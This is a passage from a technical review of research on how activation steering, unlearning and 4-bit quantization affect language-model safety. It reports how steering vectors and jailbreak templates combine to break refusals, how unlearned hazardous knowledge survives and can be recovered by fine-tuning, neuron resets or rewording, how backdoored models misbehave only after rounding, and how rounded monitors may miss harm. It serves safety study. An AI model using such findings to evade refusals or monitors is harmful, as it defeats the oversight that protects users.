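so it shifts every request by the same amount. Say a plain harmful request scores 5, the same request in a jailbreak template scores 1, and steering subtracts 2. The model still refuses the plain request but complies with the disguised one. This would explain why steering did so much more harm in combination with templates in the audit by Li and colleagues.

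Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern with automated attacks that rewrite a request until it succeeds. One such attack worked on Llama-2-7B for 77 percent of requests without steering, 89 percent with the JSON vector and 95 percent with the compliance vector. Steering also raised the success rates of two weaker attacks by 4 to 14 points, but those tests used only 50 requests, so the smallest gain is two requests.

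The evidence from the activations is weaker. On a two-dimensional map of one late layer, compliance steering moved 61 percent of harmful prompts to the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering moved 58 percent. Such maps distort distances. The two shares are nearly equal even though compliance steering did considerably more harm, so crossing the line does not reliably predict whether the model will comply.

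### Random directions

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that random steering vectors weaken refusal, although they should be almost harmless if overlap with the refusal direction were the only cause. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, the typical cosine between a random vector and the refusal direction is about 1/64.

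They tested 1,000 random vectors on 100 harmful requests, all of which the models refused without steering. Averaged over all vectors and requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied 4.6 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 3.8 percent. Rates varied widely by subject. Llama's was 13 percent for fraud and deception but 0.1 percent for sexual content. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so garbled text doesn't explain the rise. At this steering strength, Llama lost less than one point on MMLU.

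However, the steering was strong. In Llama, the vector was 75 percent as long as an average activation, three times the relative strength Anthropic used at a single layer in Claude Opus 4.5. A random vector of that length turns the activation by about 37 degrees, but typically moves it along the refusal direction by only about 1 percent of the activation's length. The measured overlap therefore can't plausibly explain the effect.

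Features from a sparse autoencoder did about as much harm. Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama with 1,000 of them and again found 4.6 percent compliance. The most harmful had labels such as "brand identity" and "providing a list of options", and those they checked against the refusal direction had cosine similarities near zero. Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one of 100 requests, but even a low average success rate can produce a count that high. If every feature had an independent 4.6 percent chance on each request, about 990 would succeed at least once.

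A feature that broke refusal on one request often failed on others. The simple threshold model doesn't predict this, because a push along one shared direction should affect the requests nearest the threshold first. For random vectors, a better explanation may be that a large disturbance interferes with the layers that detect whether a request is harmful, in a way that depends on the request. This fits the finding that steering did the most harm in the early and middle layers and much less in later ones. But combining random vectors that had each broken refusal on the same request produced a vector that also weakened refusal on unseen requests, so the original vectors must have had something in common, even if it wasn't the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues' method finds.

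Overlap with the refusal direction seems to explain much of why some meaningful vectors lower refusal more than others, but strong steering in any direction carries an additional risk. A vector with a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction can therefore still be unsafe.

### Passing ordinary tests and failing adversarial ones

Developers who steer a model to reduce over-refusal usually check that it still refuses harmful requests. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé show that this check can be misleading. They applied five steering methods to four chat models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, then measured general ability, refusal of plain harmful requests, and refusal of the same requests made with 25 jailbreak prompts that had circulated online.

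One of the methods, partial orthogonalization, is designed to avoid the overlap problem. It calculates a false-refusal direction from harmless requests that look harmful, removes the part this direction shares with the genuine-refusal direction, and then deletes the remainder from the model's activations. Its results before and after steering were as follows.

| Model | Answers harmless requests that look harmful | Safe on plain harmful requests | Safe on harmful requests with jailbreak prompts |
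|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 93% | 97% → 94% | 55% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 91% | 88% → 93% | 60% → 48% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 96% | 95% → 96% | 92% → 83% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 72% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 50% |

The method appears to have almost no side effects on plain requests, and safety rose slightly in three models. With jailbreak prompts, however, safety fell by 9 to 25 points. The other four methods showed the same pattern, with drops of up to 30 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Training them on extra examples of correct refusals made little difference.

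The good results on plain requests are partly due to how Goyal and Daumé chose the steering strength. They picked the value that best separated compliance with harmless requests from compliance with harmful ones, using plain harmful requests from the same benchmark as the final test. They had therefore tuned the method to pass that test, as a careful developer would, but used no jailbreaks in the tuning.

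Goyal and Daumé plotted the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and found that harmful requests with jailbreak prompts lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer requests that look harmless will therefore also affect well-disguised harmful ones. Adding jailbreaks to the tuning data might help, but they warn that the benefit may not extend to new attacks.

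### From refusal to broader misalignment

Steering can also change safety-related behaviour other than refusal. *SteeringSafety*, a 2025 framework by Siu, Crispino and colleagues, examines nine further aspects of safety. Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. *One-shot steering vectors cause emergent misalignment, too* reports a similar result for steering, in which a vector optimised on a single example made harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions more likely.

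In a larger study, *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code. They averaged the difference between each fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same coding prompts, then added three times that difference to the original model's activations. These vectors represent the effect of training on bad examples, so they are not harmless in the way a JSON vector is. The content of the examples mattered, because vectors made the same way from secure code had no comparable effect.

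On one benchmark of harmful requests, the steered Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers 23 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the fine-tuned model and none for the original. For Qwen2.5-32B, the figures were 58, 22 and 2 percent. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is more dangerous than the fine-tuning it imitates. But tripling the difference moves the model further than fine-tuning did, so the comparison partly reflects how strong each intervention was.

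Stronger steering increases harmful answers only up to a point. In a separate series of runs on Qwen3.5-27B, harmful answers rose from 0.3 percent at a strength of 1 to 37 percent at 2.5, then fell to 13 percent at 3 and zero at 5. At a strength of 5, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent, so a tester who tried only that strength might have concluded that the vector was safe.

These tests are not enough to establish misalignment. Both benchmarks that Cao and colleagues used consist of harmful requests, so a high score may only mean that the model has stopped refusing. Betley and colleagues found models that volunteered harmful views without being asked. The one-shot experiment is closer to that finding because it used open-ended questions.

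### Training the cost out of a vector

Li and Kasneci argue that the harm comes from a part of the vector that a developer can remove without losing the intended effect. They do not assume that this part is the known refusal direction. Instead, they learn a direction q of length one, subtract it from the vector,

v* = v − (q·v)q,

and scale the result back to the original length. Training adjusts q to minimise

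L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_refusal − ε₂).

L_safety is high when steering makes refusal words such as "cannot" less likely in the first four tokens of a reply to a harmful request. L_effect measures how far the model's output on prompts about the trait has moved from what the original vector produced. L_refusal measures any increase in refusal words on harmless requests. The ε terms are tolerances, and each weight λ grows while the corresponding loss exceeds its tolerance, so training reduces that loss before improving safety further.

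Li and Kasneci tested the method on vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. These attack success rates were measured at a strength of 1 and averaged over the three traits and seven conditions, one of which had no attack.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
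| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the known direction undid less than half of the increase in Qwen2.5-14B and about 15 percent in the other two models. Removing the learned direction undid nearly all of it in Llama and more than all of it in the Qwen models. The benefit extended to test requests and three of the six attacks that were not in the training data. Under one of the new attacks, at a strength of 1.5, the original vectors raised attack success in Qwen2.5-14B by 48 points, while the corrected vectors raised it by 1.4 points.

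Li and Kasneci state that attack success stayed within 5 points of the unsteered rate in every combination of model, strength and attack, but those figures are averages over the traits, and a few individual results were weaker. At a strength of 1.5, the corrected corrigibility vector raised attack success in Llama by 12.5 points under one template and by 7 points on plain requests. This is much better than the original vector's increases of 47 and 44 points, but still a poor result for a model that almost never complied before.

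The corrected vectors mostly preserved the intended steering effect, keeping an average of 105 percent of it in Qwen2.5-7B, 113 percent in Llama and 88 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. In Qwen2.5-14B, this fell to about 75 percent for positive steering, the direction in which the original vectors did harm. The correction therefore separated the intended effect from the harm least well in the model where average attack success had risen most. False refusals didn't increase on everyday requests. On harmless requests worded to look dangerous, they rose by up to 4 points compared with the original vectors but stayed within about 3 points of the unsteered rate.

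If a corrected vector makes a model safer than it was without steering, the correction did more than remove a harmful part. Suppose a vector is (−0.2, 1), where the first number is the push towards refusal (negative means away from it) and the second is the trait. Removing the refusal direction exactly gives (0, 1). Removing a slightly tilted direction, (−0.98, 0.20), gives about (0.18, 0.92), which pushes towards refusal. After rescaling, the method can produce any vector of the same length within a right angle of the original. The experiments therefore show that a safer vector with nearly the same effect exists close to the original, which is what a developer needs, but they are weaker evidence that the original consisted of two separable parts.

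The learned directions also differ between traits, with pairwise cosines of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three traits and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. This undid only about half of the increase in attack success, while removing a direction trained for that vector undid all of it. A developer would therefore have to repeat the training, which took 90 to 120 minutes on a single graphics processor, for every new vector.

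## Unlearning by scrambling internal representations

A steered model returns to normal once the researcher stops adding the vector. One family of unlearning methods instead trains a similar change into the weights, so that text about a chosen subject always disrupts the model's activations. The developer then doesn't have to train a new model on data that omits the subject.

### A random vector as the target

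Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set covers the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and the retain set represents everything the model should keep. In most of the experiments described here, the forget set is the technical writing on biology and cybersecurity that comes with the WMDP benchmark, and the retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced both WMDP and an unlearning method called representation misdirection (RMU). Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, give its loss as

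L = α_f · E‖h′(x_f) − c·u‖² + α_r · E‖h′(x_r) − h(x_r)‖².

Here x_f and x_r are texts from the forget and retain sets, h is the original model's activation at one chosen layer, and h′ is the activation at the same layer in the model being trained. The vector u is a random unit vector that stays fixed throughout training. The coefficient c sets the length of the target vector, and so the strength of the intervention, while α_f and α_r weight the two terms. The first term pulls every activation on forget text towards the same meaningless point, and the second keeps activations on retain text close to their original values.

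This loss depends only on the layers up to the chosen one, so training leaves the later layers unchanged. On forget text, those later layers receive a vector they never received during the original training, and they can't recover the question from it. RMU relies on this off-distribution state to block the knowledge, whereas noise and steering produce such a state as a by-product.

*Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured how far activations move under a close variant of RMU, whose target is the original activation plus a fixed random vector. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4 to 26.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.4 to 56.4 percent. The cosine between the original and new activations on WMDP was 0.11, an angle of about 84 degrees. If the training reached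 its target and the random vector was at right angles to the original activation, the added vector was about nine times as long as that activation. Korznikov and colleagues broke refusals in Llama with random steering vectors only three quarters as long as the activation.

The random vector has to stay fixed throughout training. When the researchers drew a new one at every step, WMDP accuracy stayed at 53.1 percent and the cosine at 0.98. If the target keeps changing, training on squared error settles near the average of the targets, which here is the original activation.

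### Nonsense answers, and not only on the forgotten topic

The later layers still turn the scrambled vector into text, which may be wrong, incoherent or random. A multiple-choice test can't distinguish these outcomes, because the score is near 25 percent in every case.

The nonsense can also spread to unrelated tasks. *Beyond forgetting* tested unlearned versions of Mistral-7B on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. One version, trained towards a random vector, answered with neither label for 93.2 percent of the positive reviews, although the original model had always given a valid answer. Another version trained the same way gave invalid answers for only 0.5 percent of the negative reviews. The two versions had different MMLU scores, so they came from separate training runs, and the damage may vary a good deal from run to run.

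MMLU would not have identified the broken version, which scored 51.3 percent. A version trained towards a sentiment vector scored about the same, 51.2 percent, but gave invalid answers only 1.2 percent of the time.

### One word from the forget set

RMU can leave scores on ordinary benchmarks almost unchanged. Dang and colleagues tested an RMU version of Zephyr-7B on eight benchmarks of truthfulness, common sense, science and reading, and no score moved by more than 0.8 points. They then replaced one of the wrong answers in the MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", the name of the virus that causes COVID-19 and a frequent term in the forget set. This should, if anything, make most questions easier, because a virus is easy to rule out in a question about contract law, for example.

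They also tested preference-based unlearning, which works on the model's output instead of its activations. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats forget text y as a rejected reply to a prompt x and minimises

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log[P′(y | x) / P(y | x)]),

where P and P′ are the probabilities under the original model and the model in training, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the text becomes less likely than it was, and the pressure eases once it is much less likely. As β approaches zero, the pressure no longer eases, and the method becomes gradient ascent, which simply trains the model to predict the text badly. SimNPO drops the comparison with the original model, and the version of DPO used here teaches the model to prefer "I don't know". Each needs a retain term, either squared error (MSE) or KL divergence, another measure of how far the model's predictions have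 moved.

The table gives the loss of accuracy on the altered questions relative to the original model. The last column shows how much accuracy a remedy recovered.

| Method | Relative loss of accuracy | Recovery with noise in training |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 19.0% | 34.2% |
| Adaptive RMU (target scaled to the activation's length) | 30.2% | 81.7% |
| RSV (random vector added to the activation) | 20.8% | 83.2% |
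| NPO, KL | 50.9% | 60.9% |
| NPO, MSE | 27.8% | 18.5% |
| DPO, KL | 31.8% | 32.9% |
| DPO, MSE | 58.4% | 91.4% |
| SimNPO, KL | 44.4% | 32.3% |
| SimNPO, MSE | 47.9% | 74.2% |

A relative loss of 19 percent would lower a score of 58 to about 47, and a loss of 58.4 percent would lower it to about 24, which is no better than guessing. One irrelevant word that nobody had optimised for this purpose was enough to cause these losses when it appeared in a wrong answer.

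The retain set helps explain the fragility. Training on Wikitext keeps the model's activations steady on general text, but gives it little practice with harmless questions that contain a forget word. The easiest thing for the model to learn is therefore to scramble its activations whenever a forget word appears. Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, with the forget word as the trigger. The backdoor is in the weights, although nobody put it there deliberately and it gives the model no new malicious ability.

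Dang and colleagues also derive how the damage should grow. If the forget word adds random noise of variance η to the other activations, the output changes by a random amount with covariance η·JᵀJ, where J measures how strongly the output responds to those activations. A longer target vector should add more noise, and accuracy on the altered questions did fall as c rose. Unlearning at deeper layers needs a larger c to work, so they recommend applying it at an early layer. The derivation assumes that the noise is centred on zero, which matches their measurements but fits poorly with the backdoor account, in which the trigger pushes activations towards one fixed point.

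Their remedy is to add a little Gaussian noise δ to the retain activations that the model has to match. It left WMDP and MMLU scores about the same and recovered roughly half to two thirds of the lost accuracy on average, though the range was very wide. Why it works for RMU is less clear than the paper suggests. If the noise enters at the layer where the loss is measured,

E‖h′ − (h + δ)‖² = ‖h′ − h‖² + E‖δ‖²,

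and the last term is a constant. The noise then leaves the goal of training unchanged on average, so any benefit has to come from making the individual training steps less regular.

### Suppressed words in unrelated text

Preference-based methods have a side effect of their own because they train directly on the answers they are meant to remove. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning*, by Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), reports that they distort the probabilities of the words in those answers even in unrelated contexts. If the forget set includes the fact that a private person was born in Paris, the training may make the model less likely to write "Paris" in a sentence about the Olympics.

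The same suppression can reveal the right answer. On a four-option question, a model that knows nothing about the subject should give each option a moderate probability. If unlearning has pushed the right option's probability almost to zero, the model will get the question wrong, but the unusually low probability shows which option is right. A score well below chance is therefore a warning sign, as it was for the models that Tice and colleagues had instructed to answer badly.

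Some preference-based methods also damage general ability more than RMU does. In Dang and colleagues' experiments on Zephyr-7B, DPO with the MSE term lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, from 66.1 to 56.7 percent, while RMU lowered it to 65.3 percent.

### Choosing what the target means

The target can also be a meaningful vector instead of a random one, and its meaning then affects the model's behaviour outside the forgotten subject. To show this, Dang and colleagues built vectors for concepts such as refusal and truthfulness by training a simple classifier to separate two sets of activations. They then unlearned the WMDP subjects in two ways. One method added the concept vector w to the activation h on forget text, giving the target h + c·w. The other removed the part of h that lies along w, giving the target h − c(h·w)w. Both kept the usual retain term.

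| Concept and method | Model | Measure | Original | Random vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal added | Zephyr-7B | Refuses harmless requests | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
| Refusal added | Llama-3-8B | Refuses harmless requests | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Refusal removed | Zephyr-7B | Refuses harmful requests | 90.3% | 82.7% | 49.0% |
| Refusal removed | Llama-3-8B | Refuses harmful requests | 98.1% | 98.1% | 1.9% |
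| Truthfulness added | Zephyr-7B | Picks the true answer | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Truthfulness added | Mistral-7B | Picks the true answer | 28.2% | 28.6% | 34.1% |
| Truthfulness removed | Zephyr-7B | Picks the true answer | 39.0% | 38.6% | 26.1% |
| Truthfulness removed | Mistral-7B | Picks the true answer | 28.2% | 28.4% | 24.1% |

The Llama model that refused every harmless request would have passed the usual checks. It scored 62.5 on MMLU, compared with 63.8 for the original model. It scored 31.8 on WMDP, where lower scores indicate more forgetting, slightly better than the 34.0 reached with a random vector. A developer who saw only these two scores would have preferred the model that refused every harmless request.

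The additive results are convincing because the random vector also made the models forget, yet barely changed refusal or truthfulness. The control for the removal method is much weaker, because an activation has almost no component along a random direction to remove. Removing a random direction left Zephyr's WMDP score at 52.1 and Llama's at 57.5, close to where they started. Removing a concept vector also lowered MMLU by 4 to 9 points, so some of the change may be general damage. The refusal rates come from a search for stock phrases, which can misclassify broken text.

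The retain set is again a likely reason why the side effects spread so far, since holding activations steady on Wikipedia articles doesn't guarantee that they stay steady on user requests. Adding the truthfulness vector at run time, without any training, also changed truthfulness but did not produce selective forgetting, since WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. It therefore seems that the vector causes the side behaviour and the training causes the selective forgetting.

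Intervening with a vector can also change a model's abilities. A vector for the task of naming a country's capital raised Zephyr's accuracy on that task, without any instructions, from 24.6 to 69.0 percent. With vectors for the other three tasks, accuracy on capitals fell to between 0.7 and 8.4 percent, compared with 11.2 percent for a random vector, although the paper states that unrelated tasks were unaffected. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a vector that represents worked examples cut accuracy on GSM8K from 81.8 to 1.4 percent when the prompt included five worked examples, but still left WMDP accuracy at 47.7 percent.

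### Neurons that hide the answer

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written during an Anthropic fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) searched unlearned models released by other groups for the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, so they treat each neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the text. They compared neurons before and after unlearning to see which of these vectors the training had strengthened or weakened. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

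According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), the study tested 23 unlearned models on the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP. When the models had to choose a letter from A to D, some scored close to 25 percent. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. Fourteen of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

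That count alone doesn't prove that the knowledge survived. Right answers often sound more plausible than wrong ones, and the researchers had selected questions that the original model got right, so even a model that had forgotten the subject might score above 25 percent. Stronger evidence is that the answers return when researchers change the models' internal states.

The study found two ways that unlearning hides knowledge. In the first, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's computation, much as Dang and colleagues had proposed. Unlearning with K-FADE and CUT shifted the activations on such text in a common direction. Removing only that direction raised the share of questions with the right answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. If the two shares refer to the same questions, models that start below 50 percent would not be among the 14, so that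 count probably understates how many models had hidden knowledge.

In the second, the answer forms in the middle layers and the model suppresses it just before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR work this way. They raise the activations of neurons that are normally active on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, or several hundred for TAR. This complicates an argument by Dang and colleagues that preference-based unlearning is another form of scrambling, because the useful computation in these models seems to survive until late in the network. Dang and colleagues had shown that small random noise in the activations lowers the probability of text the model is meant to forget, but this doesn't show that every method that lowers it works by adding noise.

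In several of the models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons was enough to bring some of the suppressed answers back to first place. Although the reset restored part of the original model, it is unlikely to have put deleted knowledge back. In a companion study of 18 facts, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons in 15 cases. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to contain the answers to many separate questions, but they could easily block all of them.

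A 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger supports the same conclusion with behavioral evidence. They fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that could not be inferred from the first. Accuracy on the untaught facts returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. Since the training could not have taught those facts, the models must still have contained them.

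### What a low score can establish

According to 凤凰网, the methods that did best on WMDP, the standard test, were the ones that seem to rely on a trigger. A developer who chooses a method by its WMDP score will therefore tend to choose one that hides knowledge well. As with sandbagging, the score understates what the model knows, but here the cause is the training and the model isn't underperforming on purpose.

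A reliable block on dangerous answers is useful even if the model still has the knowledge, when a company runs the model on its own computers. But if anyone can download the model, they can fine-tune it to recover the knowledge, and even rounding the weights can bring some of it back.

Hidden knowledge may also come out without any change to the weights. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's research blog, presents a study in which standard tests suggested that models had forgotten facts, but the researchers could recover them by rewording the questions and using strategic prompts. They succeeded in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026), though the typical rate may be much lower. This is a more practical worry for a company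 than a change that requires access to the neurons, because any user can write a prompt.

Real deletion would also have side effects. When the companion study disabled the neurons involved in recalling who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges, another famous Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez. 凤凰网 also describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when it is asked about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is asked who wrote the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to remove hacking knowledge would also remove a little knowledge of the Bible.

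### Methods that avoid scrambling

Some researchers keep representation misdirection but choose a target closer to the model's normal representations. Shen and colleagues took theirs from questions about fictitious entities, so that the model stays coherent and treats the forgotten subject as something it has never heard of. A 2026 method called ReVa uses a refusal vector to make the model more honest about what it can't answer. Targeting refusal can make a model refuse too much, as with the Llama model that refused every harmless request.

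Scholten and colleagues train a model on its own replies, which avoids both the random target and the forbidden answer. Their method samples several replies to a question about the material to be forgotten, favours those that differ from what the original model would have said, fine-tunes on the chosen reply and repeats the process. They prove that, without statistical or approximation errors, the replies converge on the kind the method favours, provided that the model had some chance of giving such a reply at first. In tests on facts about invented authors, with three models of up to 12 billion parameters, the method balanced forgetting and general ability better than six alternatives, and showed none of the side effects they had found in earlier methods. But the proof covers only what the model writes, so it would also hold for a model that still stored the facts.

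Filtering removes material from the training data before the model can learn it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, a 2026 paper on leaving out individual tokens instead of whole documents, argues that models are not organised in a way that allows knowledge to be cut out precisely, and notes that a few steps of hostile fine-tuning defeat current unlearning methods. A filtered model has no trigger and no scrambled state, because no unlearning step has altered its weights. Questions on the missing subject are unfamiliar to it, but so are many other questions it gets in ordinary use. The main drawback is that a developer who wants to give approved biologists a more capable version has to train a second model.

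Anthropic and AE Studio have tried to avoid that expense with GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer and divides them into groups, one for each category of dual-use knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications. When the model trains on text from one of these categories, only the matching group changes, so a developer can later remove that group. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary and has not used the method in any production model. The side effects of removing a group will probably depend on how well training prepared the remaining neurons to work without it.

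## Low-precision copies used for monitoring and testing

Developers also change a model's weights just to save memory. Anyone who wants a second model to monitor the first, or who has to rerun a safety test thousands of times, may use a copy that stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, regardless of what the weight does, so the results of safety tests on the original don't automatically apply to the copy.

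### Sixteen levels

The software divides the weights into small groups and spaces the sixteen levels of a 4-bit number evenly between the lowest and highest weight in each group. Every weight w then moves to the nearest level:

Q(w) = m + s · round((w − m) / s),

where m is the lowest weight in the group and s, the step, is a fifteenth of the distance from lowest to highest. In a group of five weights running from −0.30 to 0.45, the step is 0.05.

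| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight, W | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| Rounded weight, Q(W) | −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Error, E | 0 | +0.02 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0 |
| Mirror image, W − E | −0.30 | −0.14 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.45 |

The largest possible rounding error is half a step, or 0.025. With 8 bits there are 256 levels, so the step shrinks to about 0.003 and the largest error to about 0.0015. One unusually large weight widens the step for its whole group, so it helps to keep groups small. Kaya mainly used a format with 64 weights per group, and storing each group's lowest level and step brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, can write the same kind of file but use sample text to choose the rounded values, which limits the damage from rounding.

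### Rounded monitors and judges

A rounded model can monitor or judge another model's output using little compute, flagging anything harmful. A tester can also compare a rounded copy with its original, in case the small disturbance from rounding reveals hidden behavior.

Few studies have directly tested monitors rounded to lower precision. A direct test would run the same monitor at 16 bits and at 4 bits on the same outputs, then count the verdicts that changed. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) comes closest. It kept the frozen part of each model at 4 bits so that a model with 405 billion parameters would fit on the available hardware, and it reports results comparable to those at 16 bits. This is encouraging, but it tests a whole training procedure and doesn't show that a rounded detector catches the same lies.

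Two other results are reassuring but narrow. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a check for signs of safety training in a model's activations. Its readings on Llama-3.1-8B changed by at most 4.4 percent at 4 bits. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), a model gave toxic replies to 10, 12 and 11 of 500 prompts at 2, 4 and 8 bits, respectively. With so few toxic replies, the test could have missed a fairly large difference between precisions, and it didn't include the unrounded model.

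Kaya's own judge, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, found harm in 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies, compared with 38.3 percent in the human labels. When the judge called a reply harmful, the human label usually matched, so its errors were mostly misses. Rounding may not have caused these, since Kaya never ran the same judge at full precision. A more likely cause is that replies stopped at 128 tokens. Many began to comply just before the cut-off, and the judge tended to call a reply harmful only if it contained the harmful content itself. Under the human labels, a reply also counted as harmful if it had clearly started to deliver that content. The judge's verdicts differed from the human labels on 27.9 percent of truncated replies and 12.9 percent of complete ones.

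The second use, comparing a copy with its original, also applies to deliberate attacks, in which someone builds a model that behaves well until a user rounds it to lower precision. Seo, Park and Park (2026) found in *ReQOR* that rounding changed the internal computations of such models more than those of clean models. For a clean model, the comparison is useful only if the tester knows how much ordinary rounding alone changes behaviour.

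### Opposite changes in two small models

Kaya measured this in three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, in two settings. In the first, the model received a harmful request followed by the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, generated by a version of the same model without its refusal direction. In the second, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. Kaya also tested for over-refusal with 210 harmless requests worded like jailbreaks.

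| Change at 4 bits, in points | Harmful output, opening supplied | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | Harmless look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 | −2.3 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 | −10.3 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 | +3.8 | −8.6 |

Two of the changes in the main tests were significant, and they went in opposite directions. With an opening supplied, Qwen2.5-3B's harmful output rose from 18.0 to 24.2 percent of replies. The share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B fulfilled fell from 45.0 percent at full precision to 34.8 percent at 4 bits. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either setting.

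Llama's copy also refused more of the harmless look-alikes, so it had not become better at recognising harm. It treated plainly worded safe requests about as before, and something about the style of a jailbreak seems to have made it more cautious. The look-alike results are less certain because Kaya hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and Llama's increase is a net change of only 12 prompts. Qwen3-4B's drop on the same test was larger and clearer, so "no significant shift" describes only its response to harmful requests.

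By the human labels, Qwen2.5-3B's increase was 19.4 points, compared with 6.2 by the judge's. The 95 percent interval for the larger figure runs from 6 to 33 points, so the evidence for an increase is strong but its size is uncertain. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies on which the judge had given different verdicts, and these account for only about 4.4 of the 19.4 points. The rest comes from 50 pairs sampled from the other 461. Where the judge had found neither reply harmful, each labelled pair represents almost 16 prompts and can move the estimate by 2.8 points, so about five pairs could produce most of the difference.

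The shifts also depended on how the reply began. When Kaya started the replies to the jailbreak prompts with a generic "Sure, here is", Llama's shift disappeared, and Qwen2.5-3B showed no shift either. A tester who tried only one setting would have found a problem in one model and missed the change in the other.

As with Qwen2.5-3B, rounding Llama and Qwen3-4B to 8 bits changed some individual labels but barely changed the overall rate. The judge's label changed for 10.1 percent of prompts with Llama and 3.0 percent with Qwen3-4B, while each model's overall rate changed by at most 1.2 points. Only 7 to 35 percent of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the originals word for word. At 4 bits, about twice as many labels changed.

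An 8-bit copy isn't always this neutral. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), refusal rose by 9.2 points at 8 bits across three models, and by 10.0 points when the researchers shuffled the prompts. Their software processed prompts in batches, and a label could depend on which other prompts were in the batch. Kaya's 8-bit result is therefore a good baseline for Kaya's software and models, but other testers need to measure their own.

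### The size of the error and its pattern

Kaya ran the matched controls on the two models that had shifted at 4 bits and also applied the real error at half and double strength.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
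| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Let s(a) be the shift when the weights are W + aE, so that a = 1 is the real copy and a = −1 its mirror image. If any disturbance of this size made a model more compliant, s(1) and s(−1) would have the same sign. The part of the shift that reverses with the error is

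[s(1) − s(−1)] / 2,

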